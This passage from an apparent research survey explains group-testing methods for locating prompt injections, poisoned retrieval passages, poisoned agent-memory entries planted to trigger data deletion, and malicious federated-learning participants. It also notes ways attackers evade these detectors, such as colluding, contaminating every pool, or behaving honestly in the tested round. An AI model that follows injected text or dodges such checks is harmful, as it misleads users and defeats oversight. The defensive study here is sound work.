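The segments have to be small enough to separate the injected text from its surroundings but large enough for the detector to recognize it. PromptLocate places a boundary at the end of each sentence and wherever two neighbouring words have dissimilar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). In one experiment, this produced about 7.5 segments per text, with 11 words each.

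The separate step for injected data, such as a sentence that the attacker wants the model to classify, looks at the segments that follow each instruction. It uses a small language model to calculate

log P(later text | clean text before) − log P(later text | clean text before, plus suspect segments).

A positive value means that the later text is less likely with the suspect segments before it, so those segments probably don't belong there. PromptLocate removes the shortest run of segments with a positive value, provided that the detector then doesn't flag the surrounding text.

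Jia and colleagues measured how closely the text PromptLocate found matched the injected text, on a scale where 1 means identical. Scores ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 for seven kinds of attack, and from 0.81 to 0.96 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent uses tools such as a bank account or a messaging service. Removing the text PromptLocate found reduced the attacks' success rate on the messaging tasks from 92% to 5%.

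The binary search contributes less to these results than one might expect. With the detector that the researchers had retrained on partial texts, testing each segment separately scored 0.96 and the binary search scored 0.97. With the same detector before retraining, the binary search raised the score from 0.55 to 0.92. With a much weaker detector, it scored 0.66, slightly below the 0.68 from separate tests.

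Grouping made the biggest difference when no single segment contained a complete instruction. The researchers collected reviews of 30 products. For each product, they split an injected prompt across three consecutive reviews and included seven genuine reviews. When the retrained detector tested each review separately, it flagged 44% of the genuine reviews and missed 32% of the malicious ones. The group search, combined with the step that looks for injected data, reduced these error rates to 1% and 2%.

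Finding three malicious reviews among ten by binary search can take up to 15 detector calls, compared with ten for testing each review once. The search is still worth using because the detector judges a review more accurately when it can also read the ones before it, which is the opposite of dilution. The number of calls would matter more in a longer text, although the running time rose only from 10 to 22 seconds when the length rose from 76 to 356 words.

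Jia and colleagues also designed eight attacks against their own method, such as putting the injected data before the instruction or mixing it with genuine text. The scores stayed between 0.86 and 0.96. However, they assumed that someone had already noticed the attack. If the search starts only when a detector flags the whole text, an attacker who gets past the detector also avoids the search.

### Narrowing a passage down to a phrase

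A poisoned passage may be mostly genuine, with one false sentence added. Deleting the whole passage then removes useful information. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, describe a method called RAGCharacter that tries to find the exact words responsible. During normal operation, the system keeps a record of the question, the retrieved passages, the full prompt and the answer. When someone reports a wrong answer, the searcher replays the recorded prompt with parts of it masked:

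1. Find the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer, mask the answer there, and run the model again. Stop if the failure disappears.
2. Otherwise, mask up to five passages one at a time, starting with those that contain the wrong answer. Choose the passage whose removal weakens the failure most.
3. Mask up to five sentences in that passage one at a time.
4. Mask up to 12 shorter phrases, if possible within the two most influential sentences.
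5. Halve the most influential phrase up to six times, keeping the part whose removal still suppresses the failure, and stop at four characters.
6. Mask the result. If the failure persists, start again, for at most three rounds.

If the method tests both halves at each split, a round takes up to 35 model calls and the whole search just over 100. Only step 5 uses binary splitting. The earlier steps run a limited number of tests, each removing a single passage, sentence or phrase.

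Cui and Liu give the example of a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. One retrieved passage says correctly that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and another claims that it is the capital. Masking "Sydney" in the first passage doesn't help, because the false claim is still in the prompt. Masking the second passage does help, and the search then narrows that passage down to a few words.

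The tests of the method covered five attacks and six language models. The F1 score measures the overlap between the reported characters and the planted ones, combining precision and recall, and equals 1 for a perfect match. Average scores for the five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO, a larger and noisier collection.

RAGCharacter produces two phrases. It reports one as evidence, which it chooses mainly by searching the retrieved text for the wrong answer, and it finds the other by masking and halving. The overlap scores measure only the first, so we can learn little about the halving from them. They show that searching for the wrong answer usually finds the planted words, at least for attacks that state the answer openly. Cui and Liu acknowledge that their method may favour such attacks. It would have more difficulty with the Bob example,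 where the passage that gives the order doesn't contain the answer.

Duplicates are also a problem because every step uses removal tests. With five duplicates in the prompt, the method may use up its three rounds before masking them all.

### How many calls are necessary?

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, asked how many model calls it takes to estimate the removal score of every part of a prompt. The direct method takes one call for each part, or n calls. They prove that a number of calls proportional to

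√(log(1/ε)) / ε

is enough to estimate all n scores with an error proportional to ε, with 99% probability. This number doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. They also prove that no method using the same kind of call can manage with fewer, apart from a constant factor, unless n itself is smaller.

The counting bound doesn't rule this out because each call returns far more than a yes or no. The searcher gives each of the n passages a weight that can gradually reduce the model's attention to it instead of removing it. One call then returns the gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in each weight, along with information about how the gradient changes as the weights move in a random direction. This requires access to the model's internals, and each call takes more computation than an ordinary one.

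The proof assumes a property called stability. The effect of removing passages can be written as a sum of terms for single passages, pairs, triples and so on. Stability means that the total size of these terms shrinks very quickly as the number of passages in a term grows. Under this assumption, only about 1/ε passages can have scores that are hard to estimate. The method identifies those passages, removes each in a separate call to measure its score exactly, and estimates the other scores from the random directions.

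For an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 215, multiplied by an unknown constant. That wouldn't help with a prompt of 112 passages, but it might help with one of 100,000.

Liaw and colleagues tested the method on a single prompt with 12 short texts, one of which contained the answer to a question. They measured that text's removal score exactly and estimated the scores of the other 11. The terms they could measure shrank, as stability requires, and the new method's estimates varied less than those of an earlier method. They call these experiments "extremely minimal" and note that removing each text in turn may be faster for such a small prompt.

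Nobody tried to violate the assumption in this test, but an attacker might be able to do so by writing passages that have a strong effect only in large combinations. Even perfect removal scores also don't reveal duplicates. The result is therefore more useful for understanding how a model used an ordinary document than for finding copies of the same poison.

### From the prompt to the whole database

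The databases in these experiments hold up to 8,841,823 passages, but the model reads only those that the retriever selects for a question. Selecting 50 of the 2,681,468 passages in the Natural Questions database narrows the search as much as nearly 16 halvings would, without any tests.

Group testing can then save little. With five poisoned passages among the 50, the counting bound is 22 tests. Hwang's method takes up to 26 and repeated halving up to 36, while testing every passage alone takes 50 short calls that can all run at the same time. If the retriever selects only ten passages and five are poisoned, the number of poisoned passages is above the limit of 0.369n, so no method that has to be certain can use fewer tests than testing each passage separately.

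Cui and Liu describe two earlier systems, RAGForensics and RAGCharacter, that work with the retrieved passages without repeatedly halving them. RAGForensics gives a language model the question, the wrong answer and the retrieved passages, and asks it which passages are poisoned. It removes those from the database and retrieves again until the model finds nothing suspicious. Repeating the retrieval is important because removing a passage lets another one into the selection, and that one may be poisoned too. RAGCharacter always replays the recorded prompt, so it doesn't retrieve new passages.

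RAGOrigin takes passages in small batches, starting with those most similar to the question, and checks whether each batch reproduces the wrong answer. These are pooled inclusion tests, but RAGOrigin uses them only to decide how far down the similarity ranking to look. It then scores each passage in that range on its similarity to the question, how closely its meaning relates to the wrong answer, and its effect on the output of a substitute model. Finally, it uses the scores to divide the passages into a poisoned cluster and a clean one.

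RAGForensics depends on a model's judgement, which an attacker may be able to influence through text in the passage, as happened when GPT-4o had to cite its sources. RAGOrigin measures an effect on the output, but it uses a substitute model that may respond differently from the original.

Cui and Liu added a step that picks out a phrase to RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, then compared them with their own method. On Natural Questions, the adapted RAGForensics had F1 scores between 0.36 and 0.72, and the adapted RAGOrigin between 0.38 and 0.82. The original systems were built to identify whole passages, and this comparison isn't a fair test of how well they do that.

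Like any search that starts from a failing case, these methods find only the poison behind the reported answer. If an attacker has planted five passages for each of 100 questions, 495 of the 500 won't be among the passages retrieved for the reported question, and halving the whole database wouldn't find them either. To find them, the searcher needs a failing case for each of the other questions, or a search method that doesn't use failing cases.

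Looking up a passage's source is one such way. If the database records who supplied each passage and when, the searcher can start from a single poisoned passage and retrieve everything else from the same source. This takes an ordinary database query and no model calls. In the example, the query would find all 500 passages if they came from one account. Jia and colleagues' product-review example is similar, because identifying a malicious review also identifies the user who posted it.

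As with pooling training data by source, this depends on good records and on the attacker using few accounts. A compromised account may also have supplied many genuine passages, so someone still has to examine the results. It makes sense to combine the two approaches, using tests on the retrieved passages to find the first poisoned passage and the lookup to decide where to search next.

### Agent memory

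An agent's memory works much like a retrieval database, except that the agent writes many of the entries itself. Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on an agent that answers questions about patient records. The agent's memory contained examples of earlier tasks, and an attacker had planted three more, which contained instructions to delete data whenever a certain trigger appeared in the question. The agent received 50 entries from its memory, including the three planted ones, and TracLLM reported five of the 50.

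TracLLM found between 98% and 100% of the planted entries across five ways of choosing the trigger. Removing the five entries it reported cut the attacks' success rate from between 74% and 93% to at most 7%. At least two of the five entries in each case were harmless, and the experiment didn't measure whether removing them made the agent worse at its other work.

This search covered 50 entries that the agent had just read. None of the systems described here applies group testing to a whole memory store. In many cases there would be little reason to, because a log of the retrieved entries already narrows the search, as it does for a database.

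Group testing could be worthwhile when an agent works through a long task and reads different entries at each step. If the agent retrieves 50 entries at each of 20 steps before it does something harmful, up to 1,000 entries could be responsible. If three of them are poisoned and each can cause the harm on its own, repeated halving finds them in at most 34 runs of the task, compared with 1,000 runs if each entry is tested separately. Pooling saves the most when each run is slow and expensive however many entries are in the pool, as it is for a long task.

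The retriever doesn't interfere with such tests, because removing entries from a store can only move the remaining ones up the ranking. If the agent makes the same requests as before, it still retrieves any poisoned entry in the pool. It also reads no more in each run than it normally would. But its requests may change if an earlier step goes differently, and then the search can go wrong. To guard against this, the searcher would have to repeat the tests and compare each result with control runs.

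They would also have to run the tests on a copy of the memory with simulated tools. Otherwise the agent might delete real data in every positive test, or write new entries that affect the next test.

If the memory has a complete history, a binary search through its saved versions, like Git's bisect command, can find the first harmful write in even fewer runs. However, many agents condense old notes into summaries, and a summary can repeat the harmful instruction. Deleting the original note then leaves the instruction in the store, with a later date and the agent listed as its author. A lookup can find this copy only if the memory records which notes went into each summary.

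## Can pooled tests find malicious participants in jointly trained models?

In each round of federated learning, participants train models on their own data, and a server averages these models into a new shared model. A malicious participant can corrupt the shared model by training on mislabelled data.

Testing each participant's model separately would take only 15 short tests for 15 hospitals or banks, so pooling could save very little. But a server that sees a single participant's model may be able to reconstruct some of the private data behind it. To prevent this, participants can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of their models. (In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on random numbers that one adds to its model and the other subtracts, so that they cancel in the sum.) The server then can't test anyone individually, so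 it has to pool whether or not this reduces the number of tests.

### How FedGT works

Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *FedGT*, describe a way to identify malicious participants from such sums:

1. Assign the participants to overlapping pools, using a fixed matrix of zeros and ones.
2. In one training round, run secure aggregation separately for each pool, so that the server sees one combined model per pool.
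3. Measure how well each combined model does on a small validation set, and summarize its last layer in a single number. Group the pools into clusters by these two values. The pools in the best-performing cluster test negative and all others test positive.
4. Estimate the number of malicious participants from the number of negative tests, then calculate how likely each participant is to be malicious.
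5. Remove the participants judged malicious and continue training with the others, using secure aggregation for all of them together.

The calculation in step 4 allows for wrong results. For each participant i, the server computes

L_i = log [P(i is honest | results) / P(i is malicious | results)],

assuming that each test is wrong with a probability of 5%. FedGT has two versions. One flags as many participants as it estimates to be malicious, starting with the lowest L_i. The other flags everyone whose L_i is below a cut-off, and generally misses fewer malicious participants but flags more honest ones.

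### A small example

Xhemrishi and colleagues illustrate the assignment with five participants and two pools.

| Pool | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Participant 4 | Participant 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose first that the tests are reliable and exactly one participant is malicious. If both pools test positive, the malicious participant must be 2, the only one in both pools. If only pool 1 tests positive, pool 2's negative result clears participants 2, 3 and 5, but either 1 or 4 could be malicious.

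Now suppose each test is wrong 5% of the time and each participant has a 20% chance of being malicious. If both tests are positive, the chance rises to 62% for participant 2 and 32% for each of the others. If only pool 1 tests positive, the chance is 49% for participants 1 and 4, 5% for participant 2, and 2% for participants 3 and 5. The version of FedGT that flags a fixed number would pick participant 2 in the first case. In the second, it would have to choose between participants 1 and 4, who are equally likely to be malicious.

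### Privacy and the size of the pools

FedGT uses pools of more than one participant but fewer than all of them. If each pool held one participant, the server could test everyone but would see every model, as in ordinary federated learning. It would see only the total if everyone were in a single pool, and so couldn't tell which participants were malicious.

A server can learn more by combining the sums of overlapping pools than from any one sum. If one pool contains participants 1, 2 and 3 and another contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting the first sum from the second reveals participant 4's model. Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore measure privacy by the smallest number of participants whose models remain mixed together however the server combines the sums. That number is three for two pools of three that share only participant 2. Subtracting one sum from the other removes participant 2 but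 leaves the other four mixed together, so the server learns most from a single pool.

Larger pools protect privacy better, but they are less likely to be free of malicious participants, and only a negative test can clear anyone. If 3 of 15 participants are malicious, a random pool of four is clean 36% of the time and a random pool of eight only 8% of the time. Xhemrishi and colleagues choose the matrix from published error-correcting codes. For a fixed privacy level, they look for the matrix that can handle the most malicious participants while keeping the chance that every pool contains a malicious participant at or below 20%.

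### What the experiments found

Most of the experiments had 15 participants, up to five of them malicious, in eight overlapping pools of four. Pools of this size give the same privacy as secure aggregation among four participants. The server ran the tests only once, in the first or fifth training round. That round took about twice as much communication as an ordinary one, because the 15 participants filled 32 places in the eight pools.

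The participants trained image classifiers on three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), and about 23,000 images of skin lesions (ISIC2019). In the targeted attacks, malicious participants relabelled one class as another, such as horses as deer or melanomas as harmless moles. In the untargeted attacks, they shifted every label by one to make the model worse overall.

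The table shows results for the targeted attack on CIFAR-10 from an earlier version of *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023). The first figure in each cell is the percentage of horse images that the final model classified as deer, and the second is the model's overall accuracy. RFA (robust federated aggregation) replaces the average with an approximate geometric median, which a few unusual models can't shift far. It works with secure aggregation but doesn't identify malicious participants.

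| Defence | 1 malicious | 3 malicious | 5 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 / 81 | 18 / 80 | 38 / 78 |
| RFA | 5 / 82 | 11 / 81 | 25 / 80 |
| FedGT, fixed number | 5 / 81 | 4 / 81 | 19 / 80 |
| FedGT, cut-off | 4 / 80 | 5 / 79 | 5 / 77 |
| Removing exactly the malicious participants | 3 / 82 | 4 / 81 | 4 / 81 |

The cut-off version almost completely stopped the attack even with five malicious participants, but it also removed honest ones, and the model lost about four percentage points of accuracy. With 30 participants, six of them malicious, in 12 pools of six, the result was again close to that of removing all the malicious participants and no honest ones.

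FedGT was less impressive against the untargeted attack. With five malicious participants on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 49% without a defence, 72% and 77% with the two versions of FedGT, and 79% with RFA. Such an attack makes the malicious models very different from the honest ones, so they have little effect on the median that RFA uses. Multi-Krum, which keeps only models that are close to one another, did better than FedGT in several digit experiments but very poorly in the targeted attack on CIFAR-10. Xhemrishi and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the true number of malicious participants, which a real server wouldn't know.

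FedGT often misclassifies participants. The researchers count missed attackers and false alarms together in one score, which they define as half the share of participants classified wrongly. Averaged over runs with different numbers of attackers, the score was 6% to 9% for the fixed-number version and 9% to 20% for the cut-off version, depending on the dataset and attack. With 15 participants, that is about two or three wrong classifications for the first version and three to six for the second.

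Some of these errors are unavoidable with so few tests. Eight yes/no tests have 256 possible combinations of results, but there are 455 ways to choose three malicious participants out of 15 and 3,003 ways to choose five. Even with perfect tests, the server could therefore identify the exact set at most 56% of the time with three attackers and 9% with five. FedGT is therefore better at protecting the model than at identifying the attackers.

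The tests also made errors, between 2% and 9% of the time in most experiments and 20% of the time in the targeted attack on skin images. The decoder assumed a 5% error rate, which was often wrong, but this made little difference. In simulations of the cut-off version, the combined score rose by at most two percentage points for true error rates between 1% and 20%.

### Honest participants with unusual data

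In the skin-lesion experiments, the participants' images came from different imaging systems and the mix of diagnoses varied. When nobody was malicious, the final model classified about 25% of melanomas as moles. FedGT lowered this to 16% by removing some honest participants whose data made the model worse at recognizing melanomas.

This shows that a positive test doesn't indicate malice. The test compares pools with one another, and for this dataset the researchers switched off the check for whether the pools form a single cluster, so some pools test positive even if everyone is honest. Removing unusual participants can also make the model less accurate, since a hospital with rare cases may have the data that would improve it most. With five attackers, the cut-off version reduced the share of melanomas classified as moles from 39% to 18%, but balanced accuracy (the average over all diagnoses)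 fell from 60% to 55%.

### How an attacker could avoid detection

FedGT assumes the server is honest but curious, meaning it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the sums. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover a server that colludes with participants. If three members of a pool of four gave the server their models, it could subtract them from the sum and see the fourth.

Xhemrishi and colleagues' threat model allows malicious participants to collude, which can hide some of them. In the small example, the results are the same whether participants 1 and 2 are both malicious or only participant 2 is. Clustering adds another weakness because the best-performing cluster always tests negative, even if every pool in it contains a malicious participant. If attackers contaminate all the pools about equally, the pools may form a single cluster, and then everyone passes. In the small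 example, participant 2 could do this alone, so the clustering test would never report both pools as positive.

A weak attack can go undetected because the server can measure only its effect on a combined model. Pools of four make detection easier, since one malicious participant contributes a quarter of the pool's model but only a fifteenth of the full one. However, the validation set had only 100 images. For CIFAR-10, about ten of those are horses, so one misclassified horse changes the measured success rate by about ten percentage points. The server also has to monitor the right class. A backdoor would be even harder to notice, because ordinary validation images don't contain its trigger. The number that summarizes the last layer might reveal it, but these experiments didn't test that.

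Xhemrishi and colleagues assume that attackers poison their data before training begins, which they consider the most realistic threat when the participants are large institutions. They also tested attackers who changed their labels in every round, and FedGT still did better than RFA and Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 and the skin images. But those attackers never paused, and one who knew which round would be tested could train honestly in that round and then resume the attack. Testing in every round would make this harder but would require more communication.

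The method is also limited to groups of up to about 50 participants. The exact decoder tracks every possible combination of test results, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional pool. Handling thousands of phones would require an approximate decoder such as belief propagation, which Xhemrishi and colleagues leave to future work.

### Regrouping and encrypted comparisons

*SMTFL* (2025) spreads the search over several training rounds. The server adds a pool's combined update to the shared model, checks whether performance improves or declines, and gives every member of the pool the same score. In later rounds it can split up a suspicious pool so that an honest participant isn't always scored with the same attacker. This resembles an adaptive search, and an attacker would have to behave well for longer to avoid detection. But if participants' updates change little from round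 to round, sums from many different groupings may reveal more about each participant than FedGT's single set of pools.

Other researchers avoid pooling by computing on encrypted updates. In *SRFed* (2026), the server doesn't see a participant's update but can calculate how closely the direction of each layer matches that of the shared model. It clusters the participants by these numbers and leaves one cluster out of the average. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes PEAR, which weights encrypted updates by their similarity. If such methods prove secure and fast enough, the server can assess participants individually again, which removes the main reason for pooling them. But the server assesses each participant by only a few numbers, and an attacker may be able to keep those numbers normal.

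### Finding attacked machines

The tests can be much more exact when the server knows how the correct answers should relate to each other. *Probabilistic Group Testing in Distributed Computing with Attacked Workers* (Jain, Cardone and Mohajer, 2023) studies a server that has to multiply a large matrix by a series of vectors and divides the work among n machines. An attacker can tamper with L of the machines. The server can't judge a single answer without redoing the calculation, so it also has to test machines in pools.

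To make this possible, it gives some machines combinations of other machines' tasks. Suppose machine 1 multiplies one block of the matrix, machine 2 multiplies another, and machine 3 multiplies the sum of the two blocks. If the correct answers are 3, 5 and 8, then 3 + 5 − 8 = 0. If machine 2 returns 6 instead, the result is 1, so the pool tests positive. Once the server has used other pools to trace the error to machine 2, it can subtract the 1 from 6 to recover the correct answer, 5, without repeating the work.

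In the full scheme, the server multiplies the answers by random weights from a finite number system before adding them. The result is always zero when every answer in the pool is correct, so the test has no false positives. If any answer is wrong, the result is zero only with probability 1/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the system. With two billion elements, the test misses a faulty pool about once in two billion times.

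Each compromised machine returns a wrong answer only with probability α in each time slot, independently of the others, so tests can miss it. Unlike the misses in the dilution model of Aldridge and colleagues, these misses aren't independent from one test to the next. A compromised machine that behaves well in one slot passes every test in that slot, so the server has to spread its tests over many slots instead of repeating them within one. In each slot, a machine scores 1 if all its pools are positive, 0 if any is negative, and a small value if it wasn't in any pool. The server adds up the scores and flags the machines whose total reaches a threshold.

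Jain and colleagues prove that this identifies exactly the compromised machines, apart from the tiny chance of a missed check, with probability at least 1 − n^(−β) after at most

450(1 + β) L ln n / α

tests, where β sets how reliable the search has to be. A machine that misbehaves half the time therefore needs up to twice as many tests as one that always does. The constant is too large for the guarantee to help a small system. Each test uses up one equation, and the scheme needs more machines than equations. With a single machine that always misbehaves and β = 1, the formula requires more than 8,000 machines. Fewer tests may well be enough in practice, since the constant comes from a general proof.

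The scheme also assumes that compromised machines don't collude. In the example above, machine 1 could return 4 instead of 3 and machine 2 could return 4 instead of 5. The sum would still be zero, and both wrong answers would pass.

Checks of this kind wouldn't find poisoned data in federated learning. A participant who trains correctly on mislabelled images makes no calculation error, and the server has no equation for the correct labels.
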